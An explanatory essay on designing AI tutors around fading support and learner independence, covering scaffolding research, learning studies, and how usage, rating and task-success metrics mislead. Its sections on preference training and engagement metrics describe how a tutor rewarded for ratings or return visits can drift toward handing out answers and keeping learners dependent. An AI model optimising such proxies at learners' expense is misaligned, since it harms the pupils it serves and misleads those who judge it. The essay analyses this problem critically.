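# Fading support and learner independence as the objective of an AI tutor

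## What scaffolding, fading and self-regulated learning are

Scaffolding is temporary support that lets a learner do a task they cannot yet do alone. Fading means reducing that support as the learner shows they can manage with less. Researchers coined both terms to describe human teaching, and designers of AI tutors (programs that use a language model to teach by conversation) have since borrowed them. In self-regulated learning, learners plan, monitor and review their own study.

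Suppose a ten-year-old adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the tops and adding the bottoms, and writes 2/5. A tutor tells her that both fractions must become sixths, writes out 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6 and has her copy it down. Her homework is now correct, but nobody knows whether she could do the next sum. This is a handover, in which the tutor gives the solution or leaves only a trivial step.

Another tutor only asks questions. It asks the student what she notices about the bottom numbers, and she says they are different. It asks what that might mean. She has no idea, and after four more questions she closes the tablet.

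A more flexible tutor also begins with a question, asking whether 2/5 is more or less than a half. The student says it is less and sees that her answer must be wrong, because she started with a half and added something to it, but she doesn't know how to fix it. The tutor then gives more help, drawing a chocolate bar in six pieces and asking how many pieces make a half and how many make a third. She counts three and two, and writes 5/6. For 1/4 + 1/3, the tutor draws nothing and asks only what size of piece would fit both fractions. For 1/2 + 1/5, it gives no help, and she does the sum herself.

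All three designs exist as software, though the terms that distinguish them are much older. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built one of each for programming lessons and had 131 adult learners use all three, one tutor per Python task.

### From the zone of proximal development to scaffolding

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) defined the zone of proximal development as the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the same child can solve with an adult's guidance or with more able peers. The chocolate bar can help within this zone. Vygotsky's examples, as Pea (2004) recounts in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, included children who performed the same unaided but had different zones. Two girls may both write 2/5, but the drawing takes one of them to 5/6, while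 the other first needs someone to explain what a third is.

Vygotsky thought that what a child can do with help is more relevant to instruction than what the child can do alone. That is sensible for deciding what to teach next, but judging whether the teaching worked requires knowing what the child can do alone. A tutor that only observes the child working with help can't measure this.

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, brought the word "scaffolding" into the study of tutoring. They observed a single tutor teaching young children to build a pyramid from 21 interlocking wooden blocks. They defined scaffolding as a process that lets a child or novice achieve something "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts". They listed six things the tutor did: winning the child's interest, simplifying the task, keeping the child on course, marking the features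 that matter, controlling frustration and demonstrating.

In his 2002 keynote address, *The Why? What? When? and How? of Tutoring*, David Wood recalled mothers who simplified a task by resting a hand over a block so that it would not monopolize the child's attention. The bar of six pieces also simplifies the task, because it spares the girl from finding a common denominator, which is the hardest part of the sum. A tutor that draws the bar every time never tests whether she can do that part.

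The 1976 paper described what a tutor did, without comparing that tutor's results with anyone else's. It also did not draw on Vygotsky's work. Hendrick notes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, an essay on the history of the idea, that later researchers connected scaffolding to Vygotsky after a selection of his writings appeared in English in 1978.

### Contingency, fading and transfer of responsibility

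A parent who ties a child's shoelaces every morning is helping, but this is not scaffolding. *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (Van de Pol et al., 2010) reviews a decade of research and identifies three characteristics that distinguish scaffolding from other help.

Contingency means giving the learner more help after a failure and less after a success. Wood described five levels of help. The lowest is a general remark such as "your turn", followed by a specific verbal hint, a hint with pointing, a choice between two alternatives and, at the highest level, a demonstration. A good tutor treats each move as a hypothesis about how much help the child needs, and revises it when the child responds. Wood thought contingent tutoring was simple to describe but rare in practice. When a hint fails, tutors tend to repeat it with more detail, which makes the message even harder to pick out.

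Fading means gradually reducing help across a series of problems. A tutor might offer a drawing on the first problem, only a question on the next, and no help after that. Transfer of responsibility means that the learner takes over decisions the tutor used to make, which does not happen automatically when help fades. A tutor can stop giving hints on fractions and still choose every problem, mark every answer and decide when the student has practised enough. The student can then add fractions alone but cannot yet direct her own study of them.

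The chapter *Scaffolding: Definition, Current Debates, and Future Directions* lists whether support must fade to count as scaffolding among the field's open disputes. Pea holds that it must. He calls support that stays in place "distributed intelligence", an ability that belongs to the person and the tool together. He does not object to it as such, since many modern activities are impossible without a computer and fading makes no sense there. Somebody therefore has to decide which tasks a child should eventually do without the tool, and for those tasks Pea's strict usage is the helpful one.

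These characteristics define scaffolding but don't show that it works, and the evidence for contingency is weaker than its fame suggests. *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies* (Wood, Wood and Middleton, 1978) compared contingent teaching of the pyramid task with three other strategies, with eight children in each group. By Hendrick's figures, the contingent group outperformed the others by 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations, which is implausibly large given that 0.8 already counts as a large effect.

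Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with a plan they had registered in advance. They taught 285 children, according to Hendrick, and then tested them on the task without help. Children with a contingent tutor did no better than children whose tutor demonstrated, gave only verbal instruction, or swung between minimal and maximal help. These three comparison groups performed much as their counterparts had in 1978. Smit suspects that attention was part of the problem, since many three-year-olds could not stay with the task, and she told Hendrick that teachers should not abandon scaffolding because of this result. A short session with wooden blocks also differs from a term spent learning fractions. But designers can no longer rely on the 1978 experiment to claim that giving more help after failure and less after success produces independent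 learners.

### Software that kept the word

The word "scaffolding" spread faster in educational software than the practice did. Commenting in 2004 on a set of articles about science-inquiry programs, Pea observed that none of them kept assessing the individual learner, as the tutor with the blocks had done. The programs offered prompts and templates and left students to choose which to use. Students who do not know how to structure an inquiry are poorly equipped to choose, so they need what Pea called "scaffolds for the scaffolds".

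Hou and colleagues find that software scaffolds have often "kept the name and lost the properties", and their own survey of language-model tutors supports this. They classified six earlier designs, from an unrestricted assistant to a tutor that only asks questions. Most withhold something, typically the solution or runnable code. None raises its support after a failure or lowers it after a success, although the survey mentions another tutor that does both. Hou and colleagues were presenting a rival system, but their distinction between withholding and fading is fair, because withholding sets the amount of help in advance and so leaves no way for it to fade.

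Language models may make fading harder because it is less clear what support there is to remove than with a drawing or a template. Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, a position paper without new data, that a chatbot adapts to the learner in every exchange, so much of its support is implicit.

### Self-regulated learning and asking for help

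The girl's most promising moment came when she saw that 2/5 is less than a half, but the tutor had prompted that check. A child who makes such a check without prompting is using metacognition, which means judging what she understands and acting on that judgement.

The educational psychologist Barry Zimmerman divided self-regulated learning into three phases. In forethought, the learner sets a goal and picks a method, which here might mean noticing that the pieces differ in size before adding anything. During performance, she does the work and monitors it. In self-reflection, she compares the result with her goal and looks for the cause of any error, and her conclusions shape the forethought for the next problem. Hou and colleagues chose this model for their tutor because each phase involves a kind of regulation that a tutor can either take over or leave to the learner. An AI tutor can easily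 take over all three phases by announcing the plan, catching each slip as it happens and reviewing the work at the end. Hou and colleagues also distinguish self-control, where the learner works to a standard that the tutor supplies, from self-regulation, where she adapts without that standard. A child who checks her answers only when the screen reminds her has reached self-control but not self-regulation.

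Asking for help is also part of self-regulation. The psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall called it instrumental help-seeking when a learner asks for just enough help to carry on alone, and executive help-seeking when the learner wants someone else to finish the work. "Why can't I add the bottoms?" is an instrumental request, while "What's the answer?" is usually executive, though a child who has tried twice may ask the same thing because she wants to compare her result.

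*Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999) describes QUADRATIC, an early computer tutor for algebra that implemented the five levels of help. If a pupil succeeded after a level 3 hint, the next hint came at level 2; if the pupil asked again, it came at level 4. The program could not tell whether a pupil was thinking or lost, so its designers had it give hints only when pupils asked. Pupils can "abuse" this arrangement by getting answers from the program without trying the problem, or "refuse" help and persist in errors that a hint would have corrected.

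Wood and Wood followed 42 pupils aged 14 and 15 through two sessions and tested them on paper, away from the program, up to about four weeks later. With prior knowledge held constant, pupils who waited longer before asking for help did better on the tests. Among the 20 pupils who started with the least knowledge, those more inclined to ask for help than risk an error also did better. The two findings are compatible, since a pupil can try first and then ask, but they are correlations in a small sample and cannot establish that changing a pupil's habits would change the outcome. Wood also reports from the wider literature that children who know less are, on average, less likely to ask when they are in trouble and less able to use the help they get, so leaving the timing to the child works worst for those who most need a tutor.

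### The assistance dilemma

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on computer tutors for mathematics, used the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of giving learners enough help to keep them from getting stuck without doing their work for them. Hou and colleagues describe the two dangers as succeeding without learning, which fits the girl with the copied 5/6, and failing without learning, which fits the girl who closed the tablet.

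No fixed amount of help between the extremes solves the problem. The guidance a learner needs falls as her knowledge grows, so an amount that suits her on Monday may be too much by Friday. The value of difficulty also varies. In the research that Hou and colleagues review, confusion helps learning only when the learner resolves it, and attempting a problem before any instruction helps only when a later step brings the attempts together. For that reason, reviews of hint design advise keeping a final hint available that gives the answer. After some three decades of studying tutors, Wood said he could not tell in advance how long to let a child struggle before stepping in.

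A company that turns a language model into a tutor has to settle the matter, if only by default. A developer first trains the model to predict text, using a vast body of writing, and then trains it on examples of good replies. The next stage is preference training, in which human raters, or another model standing in for them, choose the better of two answers to the same request. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score, r. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. For work that a program can check, such as arithmetic or code, the check can supply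 the reward. The result is a general assistant. To make it a tutor, a company either writes standing instructions that accompany every conversation (such as "ask before you tell") or trains it again with rewards meant for teaching.

If the general assistant answers the girl's sum with a clear, correct, friendly derivation of 5/6, almost any rater will score it well, though it gives her the answer. The rater compares two answers and never sees her attempt the next sum, which would show whether she has gained independence. Independence here means that she can do a chosen set of tasks, and direct her study of them, without the tutor. Dependence means needing the tutor for those same tasks, so using it often for other things would not show dependence. Instructions and rewards can push a model towards either outcome, so the people who write them have to decide what the model should aim at.

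## Why usage and satisfaction scores favour a tutor that learners keep needing

A company that runs an AI tutor knows how often each pupil opens it, how long she stays, whether she comes back the next week and which answers she marks as helpful. It cannot tell from these records whether she can add fractions without the tutor. To find out, someone has to test her without it, which costs money and may annoy her. Companies therefore tend to use the data they collect automatically as proxy signals for what pupils can do on their own. These signals all have some link with learning, but they fail in different ways.

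### Sessions, minutes and return visits

Suppose one pupil opens Tutor A 10 times a week for 10 weeks, for a total of 100 sessions. Another pupil opens Tutor B 10 times in the first week, then one time fewer each week because she has learned to do another piece of her homework alone. By the tenth week she opens it once, and her total is 55. A company that compares total sessions picks Tutor A by 100 to 55, and one that compares only the tenth week picks it by 10 to 1.

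Tutor A may have taught just as well as Tutor B. Its pupil could have started a new topic every week and brought each new difficulty to the tutor. But her total is 100 whether she is learning or just relying on the tutor, so the company keeps Tutor A either way. It drops Tutor B when B's pupil becomes independent. A short trial wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the totals after two weeks are 20 and 19, and the gap widens only as B's pupil needs less help.

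Minutes are a worse measure than sessions in one respect, because they depend on the tutor's style. Telling a pupil that the answer is 5/6 takes one minute, helping her find it with a drawing might take ten, and questioning a pupil who is completely lost can take longer still. In *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026) describe a university tutor with a mode that teaches by asking questions. One student got through a dialogue by pasting the tutor's own text back as a reply. A usage log would record the time and messages from that dialogue in the same way as those from any other.

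Return visits suggest that a tutor is useful, since people seldom go back to something useless, but they do not distinguish the two tutors in the invented example, where both pupils return every week for ten weeks. If the trend continues, B's pupil will not open the tutor in week 11, and the company will count her as a lost customer.

Pupils also return to a tutor for reasons unrelated to how well it teaches. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) reports how students on a cybersecurity course compared an AI tutor with human teaching assistants. Among those who made the comparison, 61 per cent thought the AI tutor was worse at clearing up confusion and 58 per cent thought it was worse for understanding concepts. Yet students valued being able to use it at any hour, and some liked not feeling judged. These are real advantages, but they can bring students back to a tutor they consider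 the weaker teacher.

### Ratings of single answers

Learners usually rate an answer just after reading it, so they know no more than the raters in preference training about how it will affect their work on the next problem. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, point out that rewards for single answers penalise a tutor for asking a question whose value appears only several turns later. If a tutor responds to a wrong answer by asking whether 2/5 is more or less than a half, the pupil still doesn't have the right answer and now has another question to work out, so a rating taken at that point will probably be low.

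Learners' ratings of an AI assistant fit this account. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), participants rated the assistant highly for politeness, patience and help with the assignment, but lower for awareness of their progress, which matters more for deciding when to reduce support. A single star rating would combine all of these qualities.

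However, learners do not necessarily want to be given answers. Of 330 students surveyed for *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3 per cent wanted an AI tutor to give the correct answer directly, and more than half wrote, in reply to an open-ended question, that it should never do so. But only 14 per cent wanted the tutor to ask what they did not understand, and 18 per cent wanted more time to think. A tutor designed around these students' stated preferences would be more demanding than one designed around approving clicks, but still comfortable for learners.

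### Success on the task in hand

A tutor can raise the share of problems pupils get right to 100 per cent by supplying the answers, so using this score instead of pupils' opinions is less safe than it seems.

In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's program failed a test, a tutor built on GPT-4 commented on it. A second language model then compared the program with the student's next version and judged which sentences of the comment had influenced the changes, and which of those the student had applied correctly. It also rated each comment on teaching qualities, such as whether the comment located the mistake and whether it avoided revealing the answer.

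Students acted on more of the advice in good comments than in poor ones, but for most qualities, good comments led to correct changes only slightly more often, if at all. The pattern clearly reversed for only one quality, whether the comment revealed the answer. In the autumn 2024 version of the course, students correctly applied 67.8 per cent of the advice they used from comments that gave the answer away, against 50.9 per cent from comments that did not. A year later, with a redesigned tutor, the figures were 79.4 and 53.0 per cent. Niousha and colleagues suspect that the students were copying.

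The second pair of figures is based on very few comments, because the redesigned tutor revealed the answer in only 0.35 per cent of its comments, or at most about 25. The earlier tutor did so in about 6 per cent, and the result there was in the same direction. Without a later test, nobody can say how much the copying harmed these students' learning, but the finding does show that a developer who rewarded the tutor whenever a student's next attempt was correct would be rewarding comments that give the answer away.

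The study also found a link between success and ratings. Students could rate each comment, and the top rating meant that the feedback was helpful and had fixed everything, so its wording tied helpfulness to a working program. Students were more likely to give high ratings to comments they had used and applied correctly, while most of the teaching qualities made no clear difference. The links were weak, and the statistical models barely improved on guessing the average. Revealing the answer had no clear effect of its own on the ratings. The evidence supports each step, from revealed answer to correct program and from correct program to good rating, but it does not show that these students preferred a tutor that told them the answer.

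Contractor and Reyes (2026) did include a later test in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, and allowed some of them to use AI. Students who had AI write for them handed in better essays than students without it, but that advantage had gone a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. Students who had used AI mainly to explain things still did better on the knowledge test than those who had worked without it. The comparison between types of user is fragile because students chose how to use the AI and, judging by the percentages, fewer than ten had it write for them. Still, a teacher who marked only the first essay would have counted those students as successes.

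A score on the current task can also fail to reflect good teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK secondary schools by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, in which human tutors supervised an AI tutor's messages. Pupils who had this help on one unit answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils with a human tutor working alone and 56.2 per cent for those who had only a fixed hint. The ranges of uncertainty for the two kinds of tutoring overlap, so the gap between them may be smaller than it looks. But a company that counted only corrected answers within the first unit could not have measured that gap at all.

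### The feeling of having learned

Asking learners how much they learned is at least the right question, but they can believe they learned more from the lesson that taught them less. The best-known evidence comes from physics classes at Harvard, described in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019). The researchers randomly divided students between two rooms. In one, an instructor gave a polished lecture and solved the sample problems while the students filled in the answers. In the other, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the same solutions. The groups swapped methods at the next class, which covered a different topic. Both rooms used the same slides and handouts, so the main difference was whether students attempted a problem before seeing how to solve it.

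At the end of each class, the 149 students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, a gain that would move an average student above roughly two thirds of those who had heard the lecture. But they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active class.

Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook ease for learning. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active class disjointed. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively also felt they had learned more, whichever method the instructor used. Students who already knew more physics judged their own learning somewhat more accurately. Novices have little besides ease to judge by, because noticing a gap in their understanding requires some of the knowledge they lack.

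A tutor's clear derivation of 5/6 is as easy to follow as a good lecture, while a hint leaves the pupil struggling with the sum. This is only an analogy, because the experiment involved human teachers, able adults and a test taken minutes after the class. Deslauriers and colleagues expect less prepared students to misjudge their learning even more, which would make ratings by ten-year-olds less reliable, but they did not test this.

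Not everyone makes this mistake. In a similar crossover trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more from the active session. They already had degrees and a year of medical training, which may have made them better judges. The Harvard bias also seems correctable. When an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of a course explaining why hard work can feel like failure, over 65 per cent of the students later said their opinion of active learning had improved. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, a larger study, found a modest gap between classes with a lot of group work, where 67.5 per cent of students felt they had learned a great deal, and classes with little, where 77 per cent did.

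The pattern is less regular with AI tutors. Pupils in a Turkish high-school trial misjudged what they had learned. The undergraduates whom Contractor and Reyes allowed to use AI enjoyed the work more and also scored higher on tests without it, both immediately and a week later. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found that supervised exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations with no detectable change in satisfaction or engagement. Satisfaction can therefore rise, stay level or fall while learning improves, so a company has little basis for using it to choose a tutor.

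Small pilots that rely on such reports deserve caution. All eight students who answered the survey about LEA said that it had helped them understand their course, though five had used it only once or twice and none took a test. They also rated its ordinary chat mode above its questioning mode, which may have been fair, because only three of the eight thought the questioning mode adapted properly when they were unsure. A low rating alone does not show whether a tutor is bad or just demanding.

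### Why "minimise use" is also a bad objective

High usage can mean dependence, but rewarding low usage would not solve the problem, because a tutor can reduce usage most easily by being unpleasant or useless. The tutor that answered every difficulty with another question until the girl closed the tablet would score well. Rewarding short sessions would be no better, because the quickest way to end a session is to give the learner the answer.

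Falling use is ambiguous even when the tutor is not optimising for a reward. For example, three pupils might each have 10 fraction problems to do every week. All three use the tutor for all 10 problems in the first week, but for only one problem in the tenth week.

| Pupil in week 10 (invented) | Problems done with the tutor | With another chatbot | Alone | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has become independent | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
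| Has given up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Has moved to another chatbot | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The company sees only the column for its own tutor, where the figures for all three pupils are identical, so all three would count as equal successes under an objective that rewards the fall.

There is evidence that learners do move to another chatbot. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics program that students use from Grade 5 (about age ten) to college. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to work on the screen. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, college students' time on word problems fell by 2.8 per cent a quarter relative to graph problems, which compounds to 26.9 per cent over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3 per cent in high school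 and 9.0 per cent in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5.

To check whether students had simply become better at word problems, Rismanchian and colleagues examined a college placement test that some students took under supervision and others took alone. Supervised students spent no less time on word problems than before, but their odds of answering them correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, which would take a group from 60 per cent correct to about 53. Among unsupervised students, the odds rose by 85 per cent. Anyone with only the unsupervised records would have seen students getting faster and more accurate at word problems, and would have missed that they were losing the ability to solve them.

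Rismanchian and colleagues inferred chatbot use from the kind of problem, the timing and the effect of supervision, without observing it directly. Most of them work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS. The supervised result is based on fewer than 7,000 answers, and the plausible range for the drop in odds is 2 to 44 per cent. Even so, it is hard to think of another explanation for both the supervised and the unsupervised results. The worry is smaller so far for younger children, perhaps because they have less access to chatbots of their own.

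### What usage is good for

A tutor can only help learners who use it. LEA was available to a class of 41, and most of the eight who answered its survey had barely used it all term, so it could have done little for them however well it taught. Practice takes time, and a tutor that gets a reluctant pupil to attempt ten problems instead of two has done something valuable, even if its explanations are ordinary.

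*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The study tested 2,383 paid adult students on questions modelled on the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam. Participants took one test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. Those with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, which is between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27.

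In the mathematics sessions, students who sent the AI tutor more messages also got more practice problems right, and students who got more practice problems right improved more on the unassisted test. Students also tended to send more messages when the tutor replied faster. Average reply times ranged from about 2 seconds for one model to 31 seconds for another, so message counts may help reveal slow replies as an obstacle, which an expert reading the transcripts would miss.

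These links are correlations, and they did not hold in the verbal sessions, where students wrote fewer but longer messages. Every student had one hour, so the study is better evidence of how actively they used a session than of whether they should have had more sessions. No group practised without a tutor, so Northcutt and colleagues cannot tell how much of the gain came from the tutoring and how much from doing the problems.

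Usage is most informative at the start, when the pupil cannot yet do the work and so has reason to want help. If Tutor B's pupil had dropped from 10 sessions to two in the second week, somebody should have asked her what went wrong. Two sessions in the ninth week might mean that she can now do the sums herself, as her parents hoped, but they would have to see her do them without the tutor to know.

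## Deciding what the learner should be able to do alone

Parents who want their daughter to add fractions independently of the tutor have to specify the task, what she may use, and how long after the lesson she should be able to do it. She might need a multiplication chart to find a common multiple of 7 and 8, or she might manage 1/2 + 1/5 on the day of the lesson and fail a month later.

### From a task to a list of skills

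The first step is to list the skills the task requires. To add 1/2 and 1/3, a learner has to notice that the pieces differ in size, find a size that fits both, rewrite each fraction, add them and judge whether the answer is sensible. The learner also needs to know some multiplication facts.

Whoever sets the target then gives each skill one of three marks. "Must be done alone" means that she should eventually manage it without the tutor or other AI tools. "May stay supported" means that she can keep the help for good. "Not needed" means that the task can go well without the skill, so the tutor should not spend her time on it. Her teacher might decide that she must do all of the fraction work alone but may keep a printed chart for the multiplication facts, and that she need not learn to draw neat fraction diagrams. Without these decisions, a tutor could easily withdraw the wrong support, taking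 away the chart while still suggesting the common denominator.

The last step is to write down the conditions of the test. For example, the learner adds new pairs of fractions with denominators up to 12, three weeks after her last lesson on fractions. She can use pencil, paper and the chart, but no calculator or AI tool.

### Effects with a tool and effects of a tool

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, separated two benefits people can get from a computer. Effects with a technology are improvements in what people do while using it, and effects of a technology are improvements that remain when they work without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a pianist, who may keep better time while a metronome is ticking or may have become better at keeping time without it.

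A skill that the girl must do alone requires an effect *of* the tutor, one that remains when she works without it. Salomon's *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology* describes such effects as durable and generalisable, which is why the fractions target specifies a delay and unfamiliar sums. For a skill that may stay supported, an effect *with* the tutor is enough, meaning that she performs better while using it.

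Salomon and colleagues argue that both effects depend on the person's "mindful engagement", so a child who is allowed to keep the help still has to think about the skill. For example, a child who misspells "definitely" and accepts the first correction on the list may end up with "defiantly".

### Two possible defaults

Many skills could reasonably get more than one mark, so the person sorting them needs a default. One option is to assume that children must learn to do a thing alone unless there is a good reason to exempt it. A ten-year-old will need fractions for algebra she has not yet heard of, and she cannot judge what she would give up by leaving them to a tutor. She also loses only some hours if she learns to add fractions and never uses the skill, whereas if she needs it later and hasn't learned it, she has to catch up while her class moves on. Once she can do a task alone, she can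 still start using a tool for it later.

The other option is to aim for skilled work with tools, because that is how people usually think. *Person-plus* (Perkins, 1993) makes the best case for it. Perkins imagines a student with well-organised notes on medieval history and asks why only what is in her head should count as learned. If she can find an idea in her notes easily and use it well, he thinks its location matters little. He therefore prefers to study the "person-plus", a person together with the tools and people around her. An engineer designing a bridge relies on strength tables, regulations, drawing software and colleagues, and nobody would trust the bridge more if she had worked from memory. Schools let pupils study with books and then test them with little more than pencil and paper, which Perkins considers poor preparation for life outside school.

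People also use many machines without understanding them. According to an article from Stanford's business school, the researchers Miton and Jackson argue that simplified controls let almost anyone drive a car, and that chatbots make language models accessible in the same way. Miton accepts that this widens the gap between using a technology and understanding it, but thinks the trade-off is worthwhile.

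If the goal is skilled work with tools, there is still plenty to teach. Perkins uses "fingertip effect" for the mistaken belief that people will use a tool well simply because they have it. When pupils got word processors, they mostly corrected spelling and small points of style. Unlike experienced writers, they rarely reorganised their texts.

Adults may need similar teaching with AI. *Designed to Fade*, a 2026 commentary by Means, describes a field experiment with employees of the clothing company Gap who all had the same AI assistant. Some learned to treat it as a collaborator in a long conversation, and 77 per cent of them produced a document with the maximum score, compared with 61.8 per cent of those who had learned about its features. The size of the difference is uncertain because another language model did most of the marking and people dropped out of the groups at different rates.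 Everyone had the assistant while writing, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone became better at writing without it.

Pea shares much of this enthusiasm for tools. He points out that nobody expects people to outgrow stairs or aeroplanes, and he jokes about a history of personal computing in which educators insisted that users learn to do everything without the computer. He calls fading "a somewhat Puritanical concept" for learners who are becoming able to set up their own supports. But he asks researchers to work out which supports should go once a pupil can perform without them, and which should remain as permanent tools for doing science.

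Part of that sorting is empirical, because researchers can remove a support and see what happens. Pea gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner. Pupils who fill in a software template that separates observations from interpretations may likewise be following the template without understanding the distinction. The rest depends on what people value. An experiment can show that pupils cannot do long division without a calculator, but people still have to decide whether pupils should be able to.

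The two defaults conflict less than they seem, because Perkins makes a large exception to his own. He thinks that knowledge of how to work in a subject, such as how to approach a problem or what counts as a good reason, should usually be in the person's head. People use it almost continuously while they work, and they also need it elsewhere, such as while washing the dishes or talking to a friend. It changes little, and there is not much of it compared with the facts of the subject. These reasons suggest that a child should keep in her head what she uses constantly and can learn once, and may look up what is extensive or seldom needed.

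Since 1993, smartphones have weakened the point about places, and an AI tool can supply a strategy as easily as a fact. The point about constant use still holds, because a child who doesn't know what a good reason looks like is unlikely to notice that hers is weak, so she won't ask for a better one.

For children, unaided ability is the better default, because learning to use a tool later is easier than catching up on years of missed learning. This default needs a limit, such as Perkins's rule, because school hours are finite and without a limit every child would have to learn to calculate square roots by hand.

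### Will AI always be available?

The usual objection to this default is that children will always have AI, just as they now have calculators. The objection dates back to at least 2004, when Pea expected constant internet access to change people's views about which supports should fade. He suggested weighing the risk of losing a tool against the extra effort of learning to manage without it. He also quoted Bruce Sherin and two co-authors, who doubted whether something as common as a calculator could still be called a scaffold.

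Children are without AI more often than the objection implies. Schools hold supervised exams, teachers ask questions in class, and parents cancel subscriptions. Schools could allow AI in exams, but a pupil in a debate would still struggle to consult a chatbot before every reply. The college students who became worse at word problems after ChatGPT's release were working under supervision, without AI.

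Pea's comparison covers only the times when the tool is unavailable. Even if AI were always available, a child would still need to check its answers and learn skills that build on the ones she had handed over to it.

A calculator's answer is easier to check than a chatbot's because the pupil chooses the operation herself. If she means to work out 48 × 5 but types 48 × 50, the display shows 2,400, and a rough estimate of 250 exposes the slip. She can give a chatbot the whole word problem and let it choose the operation. If it misreads the problem, its explanation may still sound sensible, and she can catch the error only if she knows how to set up the problem herself. As models improve, such errors become rarer, and this argument weakens somewhat for school arithmetic. It weakens less for essays, where she also has to judge whether the text expresses what she believes.

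The calculator comparison is weakest for skills that later skills depend on. A calculator gives 0.8333 for 1/2 + 1/3, which is good enough for many purposes. But when the same girl has to add 1/x and 1/y in algebra, the decimal will not help her. She will need the common denominator, xy, to get (y + x)/xy. A chatbot can do that too, but each time she hands over a new topic, she has less knowledge with which to check the result. Speed can matter too. Perkins cites research suggesting that some pupils fall behind in arithmetic because they have not made the basic skills automatic, and that timed practice can fix this.

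The calculator example suggests that a child can keep using a tool for a limited operation once she knows when to use it, can estimate the result and has learned whatever later topics require. It does not justify permanent help from a tool that also chooses the method.

### Who sets the target

A curriculum is a sensible source for the minimum a learner should be able to do alone, because the people who write it can see which skills students will need in later years. The teacher can adjust that minimum for a particular child, for instance by letting her keep a multiplication chart. Parents know what she has to manage at home and what she cares about. If none of them decides, the company that wrote the tutor's instructions does, probably without knowing the child.

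The teacher may also decide that a task should not involve AI at all. Woollaston and colleagues recommend asking whether each learning task should involve AI, and suggest that "a conversation or a blank page" is sometimes the best tool.

Children should have a say from the start, and a larger one as they learn. A young child can choose the subject of her essay or ask to learn something that the curriculum leaves out. A sensible arrangement would let her move a skill from "may stay supported" to "must be done alone" whenever she likes, but require an adult's agreement for the opposite change. Perkins warns that schools often take decisions away from learners and never return them. For example, teachers choose nearly every problem, and pupils then don't notice problems outside school that they could solve. If adults expect a child to direct her own study eventually, choosing problems should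 also be among the skills she must learn to use alone.

The list also helps when a child wants only the answer. If she asks how to spell "pedestrian" while drafting an argument, and spelling may stay supported, the tutor should tell her. If she asks for the argument itself, the tutor should first find out whether she has tried to write one. If her homework is due in ten minutes and she is in tears, an adult may reasonably let her have a full answer, but she needs another problem of the same kind later.

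None of this requires the learner to work alone all the time. The engineer with the bridge is good at her job and still asks colleagues to check her calculations. A child who can write an argument herself may ask a friend to look for its weakest point, then decide whether the friend is right. She is using help to improve work she could have done without it. Perkins also describes learning that leads people to delegate more, as when a manager discovers which subordinates to trust. The test shows what a child can do without the tutor, and she can still ask for help on other days.

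### A persuasive essay at age 12

Suppose a 12-year-old has to argue for or against banning cars from the street outside her school. She can already spell everyday words, and she writes on a laptop with a spelling checker and an AI tutor. Her teacher might sort the skills like this.

| Skill | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling unusual words | May stay supported | The checker does a narrow job, and she can recognise most wrong suggestions |
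| Structure | Must be done alone | A few patterns serve for many years and in many subjects |
| Argument | Must be done alone | She has to know what she thinks and why |
| Fact-checking: finding sources | May stay supported | Nobody can remember all the facts |
| Fact-checking: judging sources | Must be done alone | She needs this skill to check the AI tool |
| Formatting a list of sources | Not needed | Software can do it, and this essay does not depend on it |

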